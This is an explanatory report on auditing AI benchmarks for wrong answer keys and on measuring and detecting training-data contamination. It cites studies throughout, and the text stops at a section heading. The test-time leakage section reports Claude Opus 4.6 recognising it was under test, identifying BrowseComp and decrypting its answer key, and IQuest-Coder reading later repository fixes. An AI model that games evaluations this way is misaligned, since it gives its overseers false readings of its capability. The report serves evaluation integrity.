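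Hundreds of the scans show only a notice that the image is not available online. A person can see that none of the 16 categories fits these pages, but most are labelled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 of them, 43 labelled "advertisement" and 11 labelled something else. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 as advertisements. An automated check based on such a classifier would pass the 43 and suggest changing the other 11 to match.

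### Screening response patterns

Another method needs only a table of which models got which items right. On a sound item, models with high overall scores should do better than models with low ones. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong. The grader would then reject the correct answers that strong models give, while weak models would sometimes match the key by chance.

Suppose six models have overall scores of 90, 85, 80, 60, 50 and 40. On one question, the grader passes only the models that scored 60 and 40. The correlation between passing this question and the overall score is −0.66. The correlation would normally be positive for a sound question, so an auditor should read this one.

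In a project called "Fantastic Bugs", a Stanford team used response patterns to find faulty benchmark items. Truong explains in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the team wanted a cheaper method because checking a benchmark such as MMLU by hand, across its 57 subjects, is very expensive. The team describes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading problems, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the expected answer is "4". Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that the researchers examined thousands of benchmarks and concluded that 5% could have serious flaws.

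A strange pattern does not prove that an item is broken. With only six models, a negative correlation can easily arise by chance, and a sound question may test something that the rest of the benchmark does not. The method can also miss faults. If a grader rejects every model's response, the item shows no correlation. If strong models have learned to repeat a mistake, as they have on RVL-CDIP, a wrong key looks correct.

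### Agreement among strong models

An auditor can also look for questions where many strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 chose the same answer and it differed from the key.

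The key was wrong in 63 of those cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a third option for the other. One question with a wrong key asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount, leaving GDP, which measures domestic production, unchanged.

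Unanimous disagreement was therefore a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most of the wrong keys experts had already found. Experts had fixed 85 of the keys in the comparison for MMLU-Redux, the corrected set of questions from *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Only 34 of these were among the 69 disputed items, so the method missed 51, or 60%. It also found 29 wrong keys that the earlier review had not covered. Together, the two lists contain 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the 5,406 questions.

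The main objection to this method is that models make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured how often this happens on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be 26–27%. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. All three models gave readable answers on 117 of these questions, and two did on the other 17. Because models so often share mistakes, the paper calls these questions only candidates for a wrong key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) includes a hand check of three suspicious questions in GPQA-Diamond. For one there was independent evidence that its key was wrong, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong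 option twice.

A stricter procedure adds a reviewer who argues for the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions, then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of the questions. These were disputed questions, questions that every model had missed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. The auditor did not know which group a question came from and saw none of the models' answers. It chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every flagged question, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of the 136 flags, 125 stood.

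Most of these faults were less clear-cut than a wrong answer key. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 flags survived. Only four of those keys were wrong and two were outdated. In 15 cases another option was equally defensible, and 39 questions were ambiguous or flawed. The flag also survived for 59 (63%) of the 94 questions that no model had solved and on which at least eight had agreed on the same answer. Majority agreement is a good reason to reread a question, but automatically replacing the key with the majority answer would introduce new errors.

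### Tracing an answer to its source

When the correct answer follows from written rules, an auditor can work through the rules and compare the result with the key. Xiao and Cai found a fault in RuleArena Tax this way. One tax form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the form should show 0. The program that produced the answer key kept the negative number, so the key lists a refund of $387 instead of a tax bill of $703. Correcting the fault changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

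Running the reference program again would not have exposed this fault, because it would have given the same wrong answer. A correct final answer also does not prove that the program is sound. In one tax case from the benchmark DeonticBench, a taxpayer and her dependent father should each receive a $2,000 exemption. The reference program counts the father twice and leaves out the taxpayer, but it passes because the total is still $4,000.

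Auditors can find some contradictions in an answer key without knowing the rules behind it. PolicyGuardBench gives a model a policy and a summary of what an agent did, and asks whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai grouped records with identical text and found 60 groups in one version of the test set that contained both "yes" and "no" answers. Any model that answers identical questions consistently must get at least 61 of those records wrong. Some labels may be wrong, or the summaries may omit a detail that distinguished the cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the text alone which answers to change.

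An error in an answer key can also affect other questions. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models the answers to earlier steps as help with later ones, and some of those answers are too low. Xiao and Cai wrote a simplified version of the final task with 69 cases. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 got 50 cases right with the original intermediate answers, 68 with corrected ones, and all 69 without any. The effect on the other two models was small, and one of them did slightly worse with the corrected answers.

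### Auditing agents

People take a long time to compare instructions, solutions, scripts and settings for thousands of tasks, so several teams have used language models instead. BenchGuard, built by Tu and colleagues, puts all four into a single prompt. The model first identifies what the task requires. It then checks whether the reference solution meets those requirements, whether the grading script tests for them, whether the instructions are complete, and whether the necessary files and software are present. Finally, it merges findings that a single repair would fix. A human expert receives the list, with evidence and a confidence rating for each finding, and decides which faults are real.

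On ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks before release. The test on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench was more informative because other experts had already independently revised 17 of them. Those revisions addressed 24 separate faults, and the combined findings of five models exactly matched 20 of them (83.3%). The audit of all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

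ABA works on a much larger scale. One agent downloads a benchmark and lists the files that belong to each task. A second agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the files and can run commands to check suspected faults. It rates a fault as major if the fault makes the task unsolvable, or minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it. This agent reads only the benchmark's materials in its basic mode, but a second mode adds records of earlier attempts by other agents.

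ABA's developers ran the basic mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
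| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Maths | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

These are the agent's verdicts, so their value depends on how often it is right. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* estimates ABA's recall (the share of real faults it finds) and precision (the share of its findings that are real) by comparing its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. Those repairs covered 21 separate faults, excluding some routine adjustments. With access to records of earlier runs, ABA found 14 of the 21 faults, a recall of 66.7%, or 17 (81.0%) if partial matches count.

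In the same comparison, 58.3% of ABA's findings matched one of the maintainers' repairs, and 70.8% matched at least partly. The true precision is probably higher, because the maintainers did not claim to have fixed everything. Human reviewers also checked 56 of the major faults that ABA had reported in its basic mode on 12 prominent benchmarks. They judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct.

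The 25.7% figure is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. If 73% of the major findings are correct across all the benchmarks, the share of tasks with a confirmed major fault falls to about 19%. If ABA also misses a third of the real faults, as it did on Terminal-Bench 2, the true share rises to about 28%. The figure for safety benchmarks is less certain, because the reviewers sampled the benchmarks behind current capability claims, and safety tasks often rely on scoring rules that reasonable people could dispute. Even so, a buyer or regulator who relies on a safety score has good reason to ask whether anyone has checked the items.

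### How corrections change scores and rankings

Removing faulty tasks usually raises scores. When ABA's developers left out the tasks it had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, the average gain was about 12.8 percentage points when they excluded tasks with major or minor faults. The order of models on public leaderboards also changed.

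Part of such a gain may come from how auditors choose tasks. Auditors who read records of failed attempts may more readily notice faults in tasks that agents fail, and dropping hard tasks raises every score even if the tasks are sound. ABA's developers argue that agents' failures do not explain the additional faults they found in those records. Comparing the gain with the gain from removing equally hard tasks that nobody flagged would help settle the question.

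Other audits found smaller changes in rank. In the medical audit, removing the 125 faulty questions raised all 12 scores by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models, which had tied at 86.83%, ended up 0.31 points apart. On RuleArena Tax, the correction cut Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 cases to four but did not change the order of the three models.

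Repairing the faulty scoring program changed the ranking on LegalBench's tax test. OpenAI's GPT6 Luna came first before the repair, with 9 accepted answers to 8 for each of the others. Afterward, Haiku had 91, Gemma 88 and Luna 87. The test had 96 questions and each model answered each question once, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is better at tax. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* points out that three points often separate the first model from the fifth on a competitive benchmark, so even a small grading fault can change which model ranks first.

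The right way to correct a published score depends on what was wrong. If only the key or the grader was at fault, an auditor can rescore the saved responses, as Xiao and Cai did. If the instructions lacked a rule or a file, the saved responses are answers to an incomplete question, so the models have to be run again on the corrected one. If nobody can determine the right answer, the auditor can drop the item, but should then report the number of items before and after, since the new score is for a different test.

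## What contamination is and how much it raises scores

A contaminated model has been exposed to test material, but the exposure may not have raised its score. Determining whether it did, and by how much, requires a separate measurement.

### Kinds of contamination

Some leaks contain only the question. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) points out that leaderboards with secret answers still publish their questions, and a developer may collect answers to them without knowing that they belong to a benchmark. Other leaks also contain the answer, such as a forum thread that solves a competition problem. The original source of a question can also reveal the answer. For example, if a benchmark asks whether an Amazon review is positive, the web page it came from shows the reviewer's star rating next to the text.

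The copy may use different words. The table shows four ways in which an invented test item could turn up in training data.

| Kind of copy | Text in the training data |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | A baker sells 14 loaves at $3 each. How much money does the baker take in? |
| Paraphrased | Loaves cost $3. What are a baker's takings after selling 14 of them? |
| Translated | Un boulanger vend 14 pains à 3 $ pièce. Combien encaisse-t-il ? |
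| Same template | A florist sells 25 roses at $2 each. How much money does the florist take in? |

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact from semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. An exact duplicate is a verbatim copy of a test item in the training data. A semantic duplicate is a training example with the same logical core as a test item, so learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* also counts solution fragments, discussions of a problem and synthetic data that point towards the answer as contamination.

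Test items can enter a model's training data during pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The model can also find them while the test is running, which is called test-time leakage. Jacovi and colleagues describe two less obvious routes. Researchers who test a closed model send its developer their questions, which the developer may use to train the next version. A model trained on another model's outputs can also inherit that model's contamination.

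Contamination can be accidental or deliberate. The effect on the score is the same, and an outsider can rarely tell which it was. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers are sincere, but advise treating any test data that a web crawler could reach as compromised. That rule is prudent for benchmark designers but too strict for judging an existing score, because exposure sometimes has no effect.

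### Learning the subject and practising the format

A model that reads a geometry textbook and then applies one of its theorems in a test has learned the subject. A geometry test should reward knowing the theorem, because it helps with many other questions. But if the test asks for a proof of that theorem and the textbook prints the proof, the model can pass by recalling it, and its answer is weak evidence that it could prove an unfamiliar theorem.

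Practising the test format can raise a model's score without any leaked item, so it is not contamination. For example, a model may learn from sample questions to put its final answer where the grader looks for it. This distorts comparisons with models that had no such practice.

Synthetic data modelled on a benchmark is harder to classify. Suppose a developer has a language model write 10,000 word problems in the style of GSM8K. Using examples from GSM8K's training set is ordinary practice. If the examples come from the test set, many of the new problems will be test items with different names and numbers, so the data is contaminated even though no sentence matches one in the test. Data based on the training set may also be contaminated if the model that writes the problems has memorized the test.

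AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argues that there is no objective point at which training questions become too similar to test questions, and that the answer depends on what the test is meant to predict. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. The score of a model trained on past exams may therefore mislead someone who wants to predict performance at work, even if none of the past questions reappear on the test.

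One way to tell whether a model is recalling leaked test items or has learned the subject is to check how far its gain extends. If the model improves only on the leaked items, it is recalling them. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when the model also improves on other items in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. A gain on related benchmarks as well suggests that the model learned something about the subject.

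Some people argue that contamination hardly matters, because developers can include every common task in the training data and users benefit either way. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that covering every common task is a legitimate goal, but want evaluators to state that the resulting score no longer rests on a strict separation of training and test data.

### Exposure and inflation

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found cases where seeing similar solutions in training did not help a model. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. Programs similar to the reference solution appeared ten or more times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model wrote a program that added up every whole number below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that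 understanding the description was the harder part of the problem.

Inflation is the amount by which exposure raises a score:

inflation = score on the suspect set − score on a matched unseen set

A matched set has questions of the same kind and difficulty that cannot have been in the model's training data. Riddell and colleagues searched the Stack, a public collection of program code, for the reference solutions to MBPP's 500 test problems. Their software compared both the wording and the structure of programs, so renamed variables would not hide a copy. It found a perfect match for 104 problems. The largest StarCoderBase model, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of those 104 and 33.8% of the other 396.

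The estimated inflation on the exposed problems is 71.2 − 33.8 = 37.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.712 × 0.288 / 104 + 0.338 × 0.662 / 396) ≈ 0.050

or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 47 points.

This interval accounts for chance but not for a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Programmers probably post simple, common functions most often, so the 104 problems could be easier. But CodeGen-NL-16B, which did not learn from the Stack, solved 19.6% of all 500 problems and only 11.5% of those 104, which means it solved 21.7% of the rest. The exposed problems were harder for this model, so an easier set is unlikely to explain StarCoderBase's advantage.

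The matches are less certain. In one "perfect" match, the reference program counts numbers at or above zero, while the program in the Stack counts those at or below zero.

The effect on the whole benchmark is much smaller than 37 points, because only about a fifth of the solutions were in the model's training data. StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on all 500 problems, 7.8 points more than on the problems whose solutions were not in that data. The share of solutions with a perfect match ranged from 3.6% to 20.8% across two collections of training data and two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, which is also a set of programming problems.

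### Old problems and new ones

An auditor who cannot search a model's training data can compare its scores on problems published before and after the data ends. In the best-known case, from 2023, Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

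Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even with only 20 problems. If all 20 had been equally hard for the model, the probability that the ten it solved would all be old ones is 1 in 184,756. The recent problems might have been harder, even though Codeforces puts them in the same category, so AI Snake Oil tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and difficulty is unlikely to have jumped in that week. GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title, although it had no internet access.

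OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces problems, and it did very poorly on them, so the case does not show that OpenAI published an inflated result. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) treats the training cutoff as a natural experiment, using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It notes that developers may add some data from after the stated cutoff, which weakens the method.

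Most benchmarks have no steady supply of dated problems, so an auditor has to write new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. Human writers at Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems in the final set, GSM1k.

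The team checked in three ways whether the two sets were equally hard:

- Nineteen people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- Two older models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

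Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the margin of error for such a difference is about 4 points when a model gets around half the problems right, and a 2-point drop in one model could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for the Phi and Mistral families, where models of almost every size and release did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to show larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized it.

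The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues considered whether developers had filtered the training data for these models more carefully, or whether the models could solve such problems even if they hadn't seen them before. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company would be unlikely to filter the data for only one of its models. Even models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

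### How long early exposure lasts

These comparisons cannot show what the models would have scored without exposure. Experimenters can measure this by adding test questions to the training data themselves. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and split them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They left one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. A model with 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) scored 49.2% on the questions left out and 64.8% on those inserted four times.

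That model had trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla model made standard. Many newer models train on at least ten times as much. Bordt and colleagues found that further training on fresh text made a small model forget the benchmark questions. Some questions appeared 144 times early in its training, but after about 100 more tokens per parameter, its accuracy on them was no higher than on unseen questions. When the team instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, part of the gain in accuracy remained.

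Models forget training data partly because of weight decay, which shrinks their parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ. After T steps at a constant rate, (1 − γλ)^T of an early update's direct contribution remains. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts. They infer from Llama 3 405B's training settings that it has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, but they did not test this directly.

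They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

These results do not show that early contamination is harmless. In the same experiments, models retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training. Copies of a popular benchmark that many websites reprint could well be spread through the training data in this way.

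How much contamination raises scores also depends on the type of test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems for which the model has to write out a solution. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100 copies. A single copy made the models assign much higher probability to the reference solutions but hardly affected the number of correct answers.

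A small rise in probability can change a model's choice among four options, but a written solution requires many correct steps. If a model reproduces each token of a memorized solution with 99% probability, it completes a 15-token solution 86% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. This also explains why the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40 when Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature setting from 0 to 1.

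When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains vanished, so the models had memorized the text. But the models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data, far more than an accidental leak would add. A more capable model might learn something useful from far fewer copies.

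### When later training brings the effect back

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) question whether a return to normal scores shows that a model has forgotten the test items it was trained on. They continued pre-training four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 families on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items. The other version's training data included none. By the end of this training, the two versions scored about the same.

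The researchers then trained both versions further on clean practice problems, using supervised fine-tuning in one experiment and reinforcement learning in another. The contaminated version moved ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points. An audit that compares models straight after pre-training could therefore miss an effect that appears in the finished model.

Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also produced smaller gains on two tests the researchers had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval, which suggests that the models had learned something more general. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for this because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, which may be easier for a model that has memorized the originals. The researchers' margins of error also exclude variation between training runs.

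Brief reinforcement learning on the test questions may have little effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports no significant difference between short training on benchmark questions and the same training on clean ones.

### Reworded copies

Developers usually remove passages that match test items from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much this filtering misses in Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They converted the training texts and test items into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looked for training texts close to each test item. A language model judged which of the closest matches were semantic duplicates.

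The search covered all of Olmo's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data and 1% of its pre-training data. It found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. Each standard filter the team tried would have removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since removed these copies.

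The figure for MBPP needs some caution because the duplicates it counts may be ordinary teaching material. The judge counted a training text as a duplicate if it posed a more general version of the task or supplied the idea needed to solve it. MBPP consists of basic exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and any good programming course would include many of them.

To measure the effect, the team split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and 46.4% on MBPP.

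| Copies used for fine-tuning | MuSR, copied half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic | 86–88% | 86–88% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

After fine-tuning on copies of half the MuSR problems, the model improved by about 20 points even on the other half. Comparing its scores on the two halves would have shown no inflation. A matched set from the same benchmark can therefore fail to reveal contamination, because the gain carries over to it. Fine-tuning on texts that covered similar topics but were not duplicates barely changed the score.

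Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a related benchmark, but their own comparisons were inconclusive. After training on MuSR copies, the model did no better on a set of detective stories, but its answers were close to guesswork before and after. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real learning. On ZebraLogic, reworded copies barely helped and sometimes lowered the score.

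The team also tested a contamination rate based on what they had found in Olmo's data, about four duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training examples. Compared with clean fine-tuning, this raised scores on the uncopied half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. In Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. Because 125 items each had four duplicates, MuSR problems made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the models trained on them ten times. The share could be lower in practice, since one training text can duplicate several test items.

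### Answers within reach during the test

A model with tools can find answers that were never in its training data. In early 2026 IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, outscored much larger models on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* recounts how a developer known as Xeophon traced the result to the human programmers' repairs, which the model had read during the test. The test computer held each project's full history, including changes made after the problem was reported.

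The developer, IQuestLab, reran the test in the official environment. According to the technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the score fell from 81.4% to 76.2%, and IQuestLab's *IQuest Coder V1 40B Instruct* now gives the lower figure. The 5.2-point difference equals 26 of the 500 problems, though some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. Epoch AI's evaluators guard against this fault by deleting the later history and blocking internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

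Evaluators cannot block the internet in BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic found 11 cases in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 had used leaked benchmark material. Most involved answers printed in papers and blog posts, according to a summary of the company's report, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. In two cases, the model inferred that it might be taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder reports that the password was in publicly accessible code. Jacovi and colleagues had recommended encrypting test data and publishing it with the key, but only to keep out automatic crawlers.

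Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still answered eight correctly, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points, more than three times the measured inflation. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five were still correct with the leaks blocked.

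## Detecting contamination from outside

Anthropic could block the leaks and rerun the BrowseComp questions because it controlled both the model and the test. Outsiders' options depend on their access. A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it. Others release models that people can run on their own computers, so an auditor can read the probability the model assigns to each word. Most commercial systems return only text.

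### Searching the training data

The usual way to search training data is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Software cuts each test item into overlapping n-grams and flags the item if some of them also appear in the training data.

The invented bakery question from the previous section shows why the choice of n is a compromise. "A baker sells 14 loaves at $3 each. How much money does the baker take in?" has 16 words and therefore nine 8-grams. A verbatim copy matches all nine, while the paraphrase and the French translation match none. The florist problem also matches none, because the longest run it shares with the original is the six words "each. How much money does the". Lowering n to 5 would detect the florist problem, but it would also flag every unrelated problem that contains "how much money does the".

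*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) likewise notes that surface matching does not easily catch translated copies. N-gram searches can also raise false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Training data that includes Wikipedia will match those passages even if it contains none of SQuAD's questions.

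Spiesberger and colleagues ran an embedding search on Olmo 3's data, which compares texts by meaning. This method can find reworded copies that n-gram searches miss, but it also picks up texts that merely share a topic, so someone has to judge every match. Because it takes a lot of computing power, auditors may search only part of the data, and a clean result then applies only to that part.

### Reading the model's probabilities

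An auditor who can't see the training data can look for traces of it in the model. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so an unusually high probability for a test item may be a sign that the model was trained on it. This is a form of membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. Most methods use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text.

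The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. A low loss may mean that the model has seen the text, but simple sentences made of common words also have a low loss.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words, while a model that has trained on the text will assign even those words a reasonably high probability. They found that using the lowest 20% of tokens worked best, which means two tokens in a ten-token sentence. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, the score is (ln 0.05 + ln 0.02)/2, or −3.45. If they have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, the score is −1.96, which suggests that the model has seen the text. According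 to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% still tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

Other methods compare the loss with a measure of how predictable the text is in itself. One uses the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive text more. The neighbour method replaces some words and compares the original's loss with the average loss of the altered versions. A third method subtracts the loss of a reference model, often a smaller one that has memorized little. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) explains that the difference should reflect memory more than fluency.

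Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a dataset they built from 394 old Wikipedia articles about events and 394 about events from 2023 onwards. Min-K% averaged an AUROC of 72% across five models, compared with 67% for plain loss. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts, so short benchmark questions are among the harder cases.

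### The ordering test

None of these scores comes with a guaranteed limit on how often it wrongly flags a model as contaminated. Oren and colleagues designed a test that does. It uses the fixed order of items in a published benchmark, which a model may memorize along with the items.

The test assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the maker wrote the file. This holds if the maker shuffled them before publication. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

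1. Join the items in their published order and record the log-probability the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items at random m times and record the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as likely as the published one, and call this number b.

If the model has never seen the file, the published order is just one more random order. There are m + 1 orders in all, and the published one is equally likely to take any rank among them. The probability that it ranks as high as it did, or higher, is therefore

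p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffled versions, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four of the shuffled versions were at least as likely as the published order, p would be 5/100 = 0.05. An auditor who flags a model only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag an uncontaminated model at most 5% of the time, and needs no knowledge of the training data to guarantee this.

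With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 pieces and shuffle the items within each one. For each piece, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. A slightly higher log-probability for the published order, repeated across most pieces, is enough to produce a tiny p-value.

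To find out how much contamination the test can detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten known test sets. The seven sets they had inserted at least ten times all produced p-values below one in ten billion. The three sets inserted once produced p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed them. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies raised a smaller model's accuracy by more than 15 points, so fewer copies might inflate a score without triggering the test.

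The team then tested four public models (LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL) on up to eight benchmarks each and found no evidence of widespread verbatim contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Oren and colleagues consider this borderline because they ran so many tests.

Real files often break the assumption of exchangeability. If a file numbers its items or places duplicates side by side, a model that was never trained on it may still assign a higher probability to the published order. The team checked for this with models that could not have been trained on the benchmarks. One was BioMedLM, trained only on medical literature, and for MMLU they also used GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. On 14 of MMLU's 57 files, the test flagged at least one of these models. The team excluded those files and stopped treating the MMLU result as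 proof.

The test also needs a model that has trained on a copy of the benchmark in its published order. It fails if the developer's software shuffled the items, if the items came from many separate web pages, or if someone reworded them. When it works, it can help locate the source of the contamination. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applied it to models before and after instruction tuning to see which stage of training had introduced the test data.

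### When the model returns only text

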